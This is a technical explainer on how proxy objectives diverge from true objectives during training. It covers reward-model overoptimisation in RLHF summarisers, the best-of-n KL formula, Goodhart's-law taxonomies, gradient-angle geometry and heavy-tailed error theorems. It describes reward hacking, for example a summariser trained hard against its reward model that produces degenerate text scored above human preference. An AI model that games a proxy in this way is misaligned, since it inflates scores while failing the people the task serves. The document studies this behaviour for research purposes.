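# Divergence between proxy and true objectives during gradient-based optimisation

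## What it means to optimise a proxy for something else

Machine-learning systems learn by increasing a number. Usually that number, the proxy objective, stands in for the true objective, which is something the developers care about but cannot compute, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked. Raising the proxy often raises the true objective too, but sometimes the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. Gradient-based optimisation, the family of methods used to train nearly all modern neural networks, raises the proxy by moving a model's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction increases it.

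### A summariser and its reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that conveyed the post faithfully to someone who hadn't read it. No program can compute how well a summary does this, so they paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which summary a person would pick. The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns one number, and the researchers trained the summariser to write text that gets a high number.

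Write V for the true objective, here the quality of a summary as the researchers themselves would judge it. Write U for the proxy, the reward model's number. The proxy error W is the difference between them:

U = V + W

This holds by definition for any proxy once U and V are on the same scale. Sign conventions vary in the literature. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as V minus U, which is W with its sign flipped.

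Some of W is visible in the summariser's case, where the reward model rewarded length itself. People made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the reward model scored the versions before and after. When the improvement made a summary shorter, other human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, according to human labellers. Heavy training against an early version of it produced text like "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". A human summarised the same post by saying that a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. Several other outputs from the same run contain the same misspelling and end with "pls halp". By that stage, the reward model's scores were negatively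 correlated with human preference.

### How training raises a score

A language model with parameters θ defines a policy π, which gives every possible output y a probability for each prompt. Call the policy before training π₀, and let J(θ) be the average proxy score of the outputs that π produces. Gradient ascent repeats one update:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J(θ) lists how fast the average score changes with each parameter, and α is a small positive step size. Each step uses only the slope at the current point, which carries no information about how U or V changes further away.

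For a language model there is a complication: the score belongs to a finished piece of text, and nobody can differentiate through the act of picking words. Policy gradient methods get round this with an identity that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step:

∇J(θ) = E[ U(y) ∇ log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

The algorithm samples some outputs, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each output more likely in proportion to its score. Developers normally subtract an average score first, so that outputs scoring above the average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Only sampled outputs contribute to the gradient estimate.

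Best-of-n sampling applies pressure to the same proxy without any training. Draw n outputs y₁, …, yₙ from π₀ and keep the one with the highest score:

y* = the yᵢ with the largest U(yᵢ)

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged but changes the distribution of outputs that reach the user, which makes it a useful comparison for gradient methods.

To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers need some measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting policy:

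KL(π‖π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is zero when the two are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. At 4 nats, a typical output of the new policy is about 55 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, since e⁴ ≈ 55. Many developers also use the KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves during training. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the log-ratio of the new and old policies' probabilities from the reward, which penalised the summariser for drifting from its starting point.

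For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To find its KL divergence from the starting model, suppose no two draws are identical or have the same score, and let F be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score below it, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by n·Fⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners. Since log F averages −1/n among winners, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 148, this is 4.997 − 0.993, or about 4 nats. The divergence grows slowly after that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went from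 1,000 samples to 60,000, which increased it only from about 6 nats to about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which the literature long treated as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4 nats at n = 148 and keeps growing with n.

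The formula overshoots because the same output can be drawn more than once. If no single output has probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 148 and δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.04 nats. Reasonably long free-form text usually meets such a condition, but yes-or-no answers never do.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, which corresponds only loosely to optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that change neither the proxy nor the true objective, and that KL grows at very different rates under different methods.

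### Improvement, exploitation, overoptimisation

Over any stretch of training, the change in the proxy U is the change in the true objective V plus the change in the error W. Suppose the average proxy score rises by 1.0. If V rises by 0.7, this is improvement, although 0.3 of the gain comes from error. If V does not change, the whole gain comes from error, and this is exploitation. If V falls by 0.4, W must rise by 1.4. This is also exploitation, and training has entered the stage of overoptimisation, in which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

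Terminology is not settled, and exploitation is also called reward hacking, reward gaming and specification gaming. Wang and colleagues list further near-synonyms and cite a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking requires the true objective to fall. The looser definition, under which the true objective may fall or stay flat, has the advantage of including runs that only exploit the proxy's errors and leave true quality unchanged. There is more agreement on overoptimisation, a word that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reserve for the regime in which true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises.

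### Three questions that are easy to run together

People often conflate three claims about proxies, none of which implies the next: that the proxy is inaccurate, that optimisation leads to cases where it is inaccurate, and that the true objective falls as a result.

Even a large error in a proxy does no harm if it is the same for every output. For example, a reward model might score every summary exactly five points too high. The error W is then constant, so its gradient is zero, and gradient ascent on the proxy U takes exactly the same steps as it would on the true objective V. Best-of-n sampling also picks the same summary.

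Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model with a loss that depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post, so training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. They set that level afterwards by convention, making the average score of the human-written reference summaries zero.

The point extends to errors that depend on the post and not on the summary. Lambert shows that subtracting any function of the prompt alone leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and the same is true of adding one. A reward model could overrate every summary of a post about cats by the same large amount, and the worst effect would be some extra noise in the gradient estimates. The differences in W that matter are those between outputs for the same prompt.

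The optimiser may not reach even an error of that kind. Suppose one output in a million from the starting model is gibberish that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-148 sampling will select such an output about once in 6,800 attempts, and the flaw will not affect its choice in the others.

Optimisation can favour outputs with large errors without lowering V. Suppose the error W is random noise, independent of V, and both are normally distributed. The output with the highest U then tends to have both a high W and a high V. According to Gao and colleagues, each extra point of U brings, on average, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(W)) points of V. With equal variances, V rises half as much as U, so the run is still worth doing. V falls only if the outputs that gain probability are worse than the ones they displace, as with the gymnastics summary, and inaccuracy alone does not guarantee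 that.

### Goodhart's law and overfitting

Goodhart's law describes the general problem with optimising a proxy. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording leaves open whether the goal gets worse or the measure merely stops being informative.

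*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal under optimisation. In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the extremal case, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in the reward model's training data but not beyond it. The causal case involves acting on something that merely accompanies quality. If long answers are good because they are informative, padding an answer adds length but no information. The adversarial case requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities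 offered a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant note that these effects often occur together. The taxonomy does not by itself predict how much damage each will do. Gao and colleagues (2022), who provided both length examples from their own setting, attributed the eventual decline in their experiments mainly to the extremal case. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial case, but expected that to change.

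Overfitting is the example most people who have trained a model will know. A network learns from a finite set of labelled examples. U is its score on those examples, V is its expected score on new examples from the same source, and W is the gap between the two. At first both scores rise. Later the network learns peculiarities of the training examples, and V stalls or drops.

Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. Lambert prefers to distinguish it from overoptimisation, because in overfitting the proxy and true scores measure the same task on different data, whereas a reward model measures something slightly different from the task. These positions are compatible, but Lambert's distinction matters in practice. A developer can detect overfitting by estimating V cheaply on held-out examples, and can stop training when the estimate starts to fall. More data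 also narrows the gap between the scores. With a fixed reward model, however, new prompts don't correct a flaw in the model, and estimating V requires paying people to judge outputs.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. This let them measure the true objective, V, throughout optimisation, and they found that it rose and then fell.

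### What researchers disagree about

Much of the disagreement over which effect prevails stems from different assumptions about W. Some people think W behaves enough like noise that optimising the proxy keeps increasing V, though by less than it increases the proxy. Their main worry is heavy-tailed error, where extreme mistakes are far more common than under a normal distribution.

A second view attributes the divergence to constraints. The proxy and the true objective can rise together while there is still room to improve both. Once training reaches a limit on what any policy can achieve, the remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower the true objective. Aouad and colleagues describe a geometric account of this by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, in which the two objectives diverge at the boundary of the set of achievable behaviours.

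Others focus on the learning process. A proxy objective for a large network has many errors, and which of them training reaches may depend on where it starts, what it samples and how it updates the parameters. If so, the proxy's average accuracy is a poor predictor of the result of training.

Some narrower disputes are easier to test by experiment. Researchers disagree about whether gradient search exploits a proxy more than best-of-n does, and about whether the true objective falls or only levels off under continued pressure, and when. Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) still allow for either outcome. It is also contested whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation or just slows all of the optimisation down. Some researchers hope to detect exploitation during training, for instance from the angle between the gradients of U and V or from the pattern of weight changes. All of this work is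 difficult because V is almost never available for comparison in a real training run.

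## How the angle between two gradients separates improvement from exploitation

How a small gradient step on the proxy changes the true objective depends on the angle between the two objectives' gradients. From here on, U and V are averages over the policy's outputs, so both are functions of the parameters θ. Training follows the gradient ∇U.

### One small step

If the step size α is small, moving from θ to θ + α∇U changes each objective by roughly its slope in the direction of the step times the distance moved:

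change in U ≈ α ‖∇U‖²

change in V ≈ α ∇U·∇V = α ‖∇U‖ ‖∇V‖ cos φ

Here ‖∇U‖ is the length of ∇U, the dot is the inner product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients), and φ is the angle between the gradients. The proxy rises whenever its gradient isn't zero. The true objective rises if φ is below 90 degrees and falls if it is above. At 90 degrees, V doesn't change to this order of approximation, so the proxy's whole gain is error.

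Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, calls cos φ the "optimization efficiency" and uses it to restate two cases from the taxonomy of Goodhart's law. In the regressional case the efficiency is below 1, and in the extremal case it is below 0 during part of training. Fronsdal also defines "optimization pressure" as the efficiency times the length of the proxy's gradient at one point, so it does not measure how much optimisation has taken place.

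The cosine gives the direction of the change in V. Its size relative to the proxy's gain depends on the lengths of the gradients as well:

change in V / change in U ≈ (‖∇V‖ / ‖∇U‖) cos φ

*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2020) studies a version of this ratio for overfitting. Its "one-step generalization ratio" is the expected fall in test loss from one training step, divided by the expected fall in training loss. The ratio is near 1 when nearly all of the gain carries over to new examples and 0 when none does.

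### The part of the step that does nothing for V

Any proxy gradient splits into a part p along the line of ∇V and a part q at right angles to it:

∇U = p + q, with p = (∇U·∇V / ‖∇V‖²) ∇V

To first order, moving by αp changes V by α ∇U·∇V, the same amount as the full step α∇U, and moving by αq does not change V. Both parts raise the proxy, p by α‖p‖² and q by α‖q‖², and by Pythagoras these add up to α‖∇U‖². A fraction cos² φ of the proxy's gain therefore comes from p, and the rest comes from q.

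When the cosine between the proxy gradient and ∇V is 0.1, 99% of the proxy's gain comes from movement that has no effect on the true objective V, but V still rises because the other 1% comes from movement along ∇V. At a cosine of −0.1 the split is the same, but the 1% comes from movement against ∇V, which lowers V.

*AlignedHPO* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2026) uses this geometry to improve a proxy during training. It adjusts the settings of a training loss, such as its weights and margins, to align the loss's gradient with the gradient of a validation objective. Maximising the inner product of the two gradients can make the training gradient longer without improving its direction, which amounts to raising the learning rate. The cosine avoids this problem because it does not depend on length, and its derivative involves only the part of the validation gradient that is perpendicular to the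 training gradient.

### Two hills

Take two parameters and two round hills of the same shape, with peaks in different places:

U(θ) = −‖θ − u‖²/2, with u = (4, 0)

V(θ) = −‖θ − v‖²/2, with v = (3, 2)

The gradients are ∇U = u − θ and ∇V = v − θ, so each points at the peak of its own function. Following ∇U from (0, 0) in small steps leads along the horizontal axis to (4, 0).

| θ | U | V | Gradient cosine | Change in V per unit of U |
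|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −8 | −6.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | −4.5 | −4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | −2.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (3.5, 0) | −0.125 | −2.125 | −0.24 | −1 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | undefined | undefined |

At the start, ∇U is (4, 0) and ∇V is (3, 2). Their inner product is 12 and their lengths are 4 and √13, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.83. About 69% of the proxy's first gain comes from p and 31% from q. V rises from −6.5 to −2 at (3, 0), where the two gradients are perpendicular. Over the last unit of the path, V falls to −2.5 while U keeps rising, so this stretch is overoptimisation. V still ends 4 points higher than it began.

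The proxy error W is θ₁ − 2θ₂ − 1.5, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two parameters. It grows at a constant rate of 1 per unit of distance along the whole path. V's slope starts at 3 and drops by 1 per unit. Past (3, 0), V falls more slowly than W rises, so the proxy continues to increase.

A small step lowers V wherever (u − θ)·(v − θ) is negative. Let m be the midpoint between the peaks. Then u − θ = (m − θ) + (u − v)/2 and v − θ = (m − θ) − (u − v)/2, and multiplying these out gives

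(u − θ)·(v − θ) = ‖θ − m‖² − ‖u − v‖²/4

The right-hand side is negative exactly when the distance from θ to m is less than half the distance between the peaks. So the region where small steps lower V is the inside of the ball whose diameter is the line segment from u to v. On the ball's surface, the rate of change of V is zero. This holds for any number of parameters. With two, the ball is a disc centred on (3.5, 1) with a radius of about 1.12. The path enters it at (3, 0) and ends on its edge at (4, 0).

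A better proxy, with u nearer to v, has a smaller ball. Some paths miss the ball. For example, a run that starts at (5, −2) approaches u from the side facing away from v, and V rises all the way. If the hills weren't round, the region would have a different shape.

### When the step isn't small

Over a step of finite length V's own gradient changes, and the expansion needs a second-order term:

V(θ + α∇U) ≈ V(θ) + α ∇U·∇V + ½ α² ∇Uᵀ H ∇U

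The Hessian H is the matrix of V's second derivatives. The last term is negative if V curves downwards along the step. In the two-hills example it equals −½α²(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), so the perpendicular part q, which has no first-order effect on V, lowers V at second order.

To get a guarantee, suppose that ∇V never changes by more than L per unit of distance. After a fraction s of the step, ∇V has changed by at most sLα‖∇U‖. The possible loss of slope grows in proportion to s, and its average over the whole step is half its final value:

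change in V ≥ α ∇U·∇V − ½ L α² ‖∇U‖²

V is therefore certain to rise if

cos φ > α L ‖∇U‖ / (2 ‖∇V‖)

The review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves the same inequality for losses, and for steps in any direction.

Fronsdal's theorem has the condition cos φ > α C ‖∇U‖ / ‖∇V‖, where C is the largest curvature of V anywhere and corresponds to L. The factor ½ is missing because the proof uses the mean value theorem, by which the change in V equals the slope at some point along the step times the distance. The proof doesn't locate that point, so it assumes the worst case, the far end of the step, where ∇V may have changed most. The theorem is correct, but its threshold is twice as high as it needs to be.

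In the two-hills example, L is 1. From (0, 0), Fronsdal's condition guarantees that V rises for α below 0.75, and the standard condition guarantees it for α below 1.5. A step with α = 1 lands exactly on u and raises V from −6.5 to −2.5, but Fronsdal's condition requires a cosine above 1.1 for this step, which is impossible. The standard limit is exact here because V curves equally in every direction. At α = 1.6, the step overshoots u and lands on (6.4, 0). U rises from −8 to −2.88 while V falls to −7.78, even though the cosine at the starting point was 0.83.

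The required cosine grows as ‖∇V‖ shrinks, so a proxy that is good enough far from V's peak may not be good enough close to it. The convergence results in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* allow the average step to differ in direction from the true gradient, but they require its length to stay within a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length. They therefore cover training on a proxy only if the proxy's gradient vanishes wherever ∇V does. In the example, ∇U is (1, −2) at V's peak v, so gradient ascent on U moves away from the peak.

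### Training and test gradients in real networks

The angle is easy to measure in overfitting, because a labelled test set provides the gradient of V. Fronsdal trained a three-layer network with 50 hidden neurons on 10 points from a noisy linear model. Training loss fell throughout. Test loss fell for about 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then began to rise, at about the same time as the angle between the training and test gradients passed 90 degrees. After 20 epochs, the angle oscillated just above 90 degrees. The training gradient's length shrank towards zero, while the test gradient's length stayed around 5.

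The match in timing is close to a mathematical necessity when steps are small. The angle settling so near 90 degrees is more interesting. Fronsdal attributes the oscillation to the training gradient being short, since a small change can greatly alter a short vector's direction. High dimension also has an effect, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size. For 1,000 parameters that is about 0.03, which puts the angle within two degrees of 90. An angle slightly above 90 degrees could therefore mean a mild conflict or no relationship. Either way, each step does little damage, because the damage is proportional to the length of the training gradient, which is short.

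Sampling noise alone should not raise the average angle above 90 degrees. Liu and colleagues assume that the parameters haven't yet adapted to the training sample. The training and test gradients are then independent noisy estimates of one underlying gradient g, so their expected inner product is ‖g‖², which can't be negative. Under this assumption, the one-step ratio lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the sample grows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the resulting formula fitted well early in training and less well later, when the parameters depended on the sample. A lasting angle above 90 degrees, as in Fronsdal's run, suggests that the parameters have adapted to the sample.

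*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measured alignment in larger networks, including image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model. It compared the gradients of pairs of single examples, such as one from the training set and one from the validation set. Once overfitting began, the average alignment fell back towards zero, even for images of the same class. This agrees with Fronsdal's result, but the average over pairs is a less direct guide to when V turns than the angle between the two full gradients.

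### What the angle leaves out

The test requires ∇V, the gradient of V. When V is human judgement, people would have to score a fresh batch of outputs at every checkpoint to get a policy-gradient estimate of ∇V, and the estimate would still be noisy. Some language-model researchers therefore look for geometric signals that don't involve ∇V, such as drift from a trusted learning trajectory in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

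Even when ∇V is known, the angle describes only the current step. If the proxy's peak in the two-hills example is moved from (4, 0) to (40, 0), the cosine at (0, 0) is still 0.83, but training ends with V at −686.5 instead of −2.5.

A negative cosine can also mislead. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) train a network on a main task and an auxiliary one, and use the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient isn't negative. They prove that a version of this rule still converges on the main task if steps are small enough, but warn that a negative cosine at one step doesn't show that the auxiliary loss would slow training overall. When they paired unrelated image classes, the rule began to block the harmful task only after about 15,000 steps. They attribute the delay partly to noise in the cosine.

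The cosine also depends on the units of the parameters. At (2, 1) in the two-hills example, ∇U is (2, −1) and ∇V is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.32. If the second parameter is measured in units twice as large, both objectives change twice as fast per unit of that parameter, so the gradients become (2, −2) and (1, 2), and the cosine becomes −0.32. The hills are the same, but gradient ascent on U now moves the second parameter four times as far in the old units, which makes V fall instead of rising.

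Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace such inconsistencies to an unstated choice of how to measure distance between parameter settings. The inner product of ∇V with an actual step Δθ doesn't depend on that choice:

change in V ≈ ∇V·Δθ

For the step that lowers V, the dot product is −2α in both the old units, (1, 1)·(2α, −4α), and the new units, (1, 2)·(2α, −2α).

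The vector to compare with ∇V is the update that the optimiser makes. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This rescales each parameter's step separately, so the update can make quite a different angle with ∇V than the raw gradient does. Fort and colleagues trained their networks with Adam but compared raw gradients, so they did not measure the alignment of the updates Adam made.

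Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, compared Adam's update with the raw gradient as a way to select training data. They selected the 5% of about 270,000 examples whose updates best matched the gradients of a few validation examples, then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on them. Selecting with Adam's update gave an average benchmark score of 50.5, against 49.7 with the raw gradient and 46.0 with random selection. The gain over the raw gradient is small, and the raw gradient did slightly better on one of the three benchmarks.

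Adam's running average also mixes in past gradients. *Cautious Optimizers* (2024) points out that the update in any such momentum method can conflict with the current gradient, so even the training loss may rise after an arbitrarily small step. A fall in V alone therefore doesn't show exploitation, because the proxy U may be falling too. To first order, a step exploits the proxy if ∇U·Δθ is positive and ∇V·Δθ is zero or negative.

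## The view that a noisy proxy still leads towards the goal

A small gradient step on the proxy improves the true objective V when the angle between their gradients is below 90 degrees. Nobody can check that angle throughout a real training run, so predicting the outcome requires an assumption about the proxy error W. The optimistic assumption is that W behaves like noise, unrelated to V and equally large everywhere. Under this assumption, much of the proxy's gain is error, but V keeps rising too.

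### Gradients that agree on average

John Maxwell argued for this view in 2019, in a discussion of an experiment comparing gradient search with random sampling. Take a single parameter and write U′, V′ and W′ for the slopes of the three functions at a randomly chosen point. Since U = V + W, the slopes add up in the same way, and

Cov(U′, V′) = Cov(V′ + W′, V′) = Var(V′) + Cov(W′, V′)

If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the last term is zero. The covariance of U′ and V′ is then the variance of V′, which can't be negative, however large the error is.

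With many parameters, a small step changes V by α ∇U·∇V, so the average inner product is what counts:

E[∇U·∇V] = E‖∇V‖² + E[∇W·∇V]

When the last term is zero, a step on the proxy on average raises V as much as a step on V itself with the same α, but the step is longer and most of it may not help raise V. If ∇W is typically ten times as long as ∇V, the proxy rises about 101 times as much as V, and the cosine between ∇U and ∇V is about 0.1.

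Maxwell also gave a picture in which V is a tilted plane and W is a field of spikes. Gradient ascent from a point between two spikes will climb one of them, and the tilt makes it more likely to climb the one higher up the plane. The highest points of U tend to be on top of spikes that are high up the plane.

Zero covariance alone does not make the average inner product zero. In the two-hills example, the gradient of W is (1, −2) everywhere. A constant has no covariance with anything, so Maxwell's condition holds exactly, yet V falls over the last part of the path. For the average inner product to be zero, the error's gradients must also average to zero, or their average must be perpendicular to the average gradient of V. A proxy that consistently rewards length can fail to meet this requirement.

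The average is also over random points, and training doesn't stay at random points. At a peak of U, ∇U is zero, so ∇W = −∇V. Unless both are zero, the gradients of the goal and the error then point in exactly opposite directions, even if they were unrelated at the start. Maxwell's argument is therefore much stronger early in training than at the end.

### The highest score as the best guess

John Wentworth's companion argument does not use gradients. Suppose a developer can see the proxy score U of every candidate and knows nothing useful about the error. Then the candidate with the highest U also has the highest expected true value V, and the developer should pick it. Wentworth therefore looked for the cause of Goodhart's law in trade-offs between what people measure and what they leave out.

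The argument works whenever the expected V of an output increases with its score. Suppose V and W are independent and normal, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The share of the proxy's variance that comes from V is then one half, and

E[V | U = 4] = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

An output that scores 4 most likely has 2 points of quality and 2 of error, so the proxy overstates its quality by 2. But outputs that score 8 have an expected quality of 4, so selecting for higher scores still helps. An output that scores 4 has only a 0.2% chance of being worse than average.

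If W has variance 4, the share falls to one fifth and E[V | U = 4] is 0.8. U then exceeds expected V by 3.2, and the output has a 19% chance of being worse than average. Expected V still doubles to 1.6 when U rises to 8.

The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) contains a formula for the best-measured of n candidates, which for purely random error gives

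true gain = h² σ κₙ and overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from V, and κₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, about 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. With error of variance 4, going from 10 samples to 100 raises both the true gain, from 0.69 to 1.12, and the overstatement, from 2.75 to 4.49.

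*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this regressional case as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects the overestimate. When the error has the same distribution for every candidate, the correction doesn't change their ranking, so the developer should still choose the same candidate but expect a lower true value from it.

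If the proxy differed from the true reward only by independent normal noise, true reward would always rise with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, in which true reward eventually fell, so at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

### Why the tail of the error decides

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) warn that normal distributions are a misleading default because they make very large errors extremely rare.

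The example below shows what changes with other distributions. Half of all outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). The columns differ only in the shape of the error's distribution. In every column, the error is independent of V and has mean 0 and variance 3, so the correlation between U and V is 0.5.

| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Laplace error | Expected V, Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
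|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

To reach a score of 10, a good output needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 11. How much a high score reveals about quality depends on how much rarer the larger error is. With normal error, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one as scores rise, so bad outputs disappear from the highest scores. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, so the larger error is always rarer by the same factor of about 5, and expected V stays constant as scores rise. Student's t has a tail that shrinks only as a power of the error's size. An error of 101 is almost as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives hardly any information about quality.

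At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is the best of the three, so a developer who selected only moderately would see no sign of a problem.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-n when V is bounded and the error is independent of V. As n grows, the expected V of the chosen output approaches V's maximum under normal error, a plateau under Laplace error, and V's plain average under heavy-tailed error.

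Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for selection above a threshold t. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

eˢˣ P(W > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

so that its tail is thicker than any exponential tail. They also use a slightly stronger property. W is subexponential if, for two independent draws W₁ and W₂,

P(W₁ + W₂ > x) / P(W > x) → 2 as x → ∞

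This means that when the total is very large, one of the draws almost always accounts for it.

Suppose V and W are independent and V has a finite mean. If V has no upper bound and P(W > t + 1)/P(W > t) → 0, as for normal error, then E[V | U > t] → ∞. The proof compares outputs below some quality c with outputs above c + 1. Those below c need at least one more point of error to pass the threshold than those above c + 1, and as t rises, errors that much larger become vanishingly rare by comparison.

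If instead W is subexponential, and tᵖ P(V > t)/P(W > t) → 0 for some p > 1, then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]. The second condition means that V's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. Kwa and Thomas call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because extreme selection achieves no more than no selection. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than W, extreme selection selects for high V. Kwa and colleagues also show that heavy tails can make a KL penalty ineffective.

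If the error is independent of V, selection can't reduce expected V below its starting level. For any fixed error w, selection only requires that V exceed t − w, which can't lower the average of V. Expected V can still rise and then fall back to where it started.

To study the tails of a real reward model, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were harder to classify, and a direct search for high-scoring sequences found only modest rewards. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it. If the error is light-tailed, the theorem is consistent with the decline that Gao and colleagues observed only if another of its assumptions fails. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely the independence assumption.

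### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

A proxy can stop distinguishing better outputs from worse ones among those it selects, without making the selected outputs worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take the share α of outputs with the highest proxy scores and compute the correlation within it between the proxy U and the true objective V. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero as α shrinks, and strong if it is negative. In a third, infinite version, the expected V of the selected outputs falls without limit.

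By this definition even normal error produces a weak Goodhart's law, because the correlation tends to zero, though extremely slowly. Yet V keeps rising. Definitions from 2025 deal with this by also looking at where V ends up as the selection threshold rises, and they don't assume that V and W are independent:

- There is no Goodhart effect if the correlation among selected outputs stays positive beyond some threshold and expected V tends to its maximum.
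- The effect is benign if the correlation tends to zero but expected V still tends to its maximum.
- It is weak if, beyond some threshold, expected V stays below a fixed level that is short of the maximum.
- It is strong if expected V tends to its minimum.

The two sets of labels disagree on cases that El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out:

| True objective and error | Expected V under extreme selection | Label by correlation | Label by where V ends up |
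|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| V uniform on [0, 1], exponential error | Stops short of its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| V uniform on [0, 1], power-law error | Returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| V unbounded below, error tail heaviest where V is lowest | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

The correlation in the power-law row is negative because, with such tails, outputs that require a larger error to reach the threshold tend to overshoot it by more. Suppose the error's density falls as the fourth power of its size and the threshold is 11. An output with V = 1 passes only if its error is at least 10, and those that pass score 16 on average. An output with V = 0 requires an error of at least 11, and those that pass average 16.5. Among the selected outputs, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

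In the last row, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, so checking the mean and variance would not reveal the danger. The danger requires only that the error have a heavier tail for bad outputs than for good ones, which cannot happen if the error is independent of V.

### When the size of the error depends on quality

If the error is not independent of V, light tails no longer guarantee that V keeps rising. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. If the error is normal with variance 4 for every output, stricter selection raises expected V without limit. If the error is removed from outputs whose V lies outside the range −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but the expected V of the selected outputs tends to 1. Almost all extreme scores then come from outputs inside the range with large errors, because outputs above the range can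 reach such scores only through an extreme V, which is much rarer. Inside the range, outputs with higher V need slightly less error to pass the threshold, and at extreme thresholds this strongly favours those near 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which overlooks this last effect.

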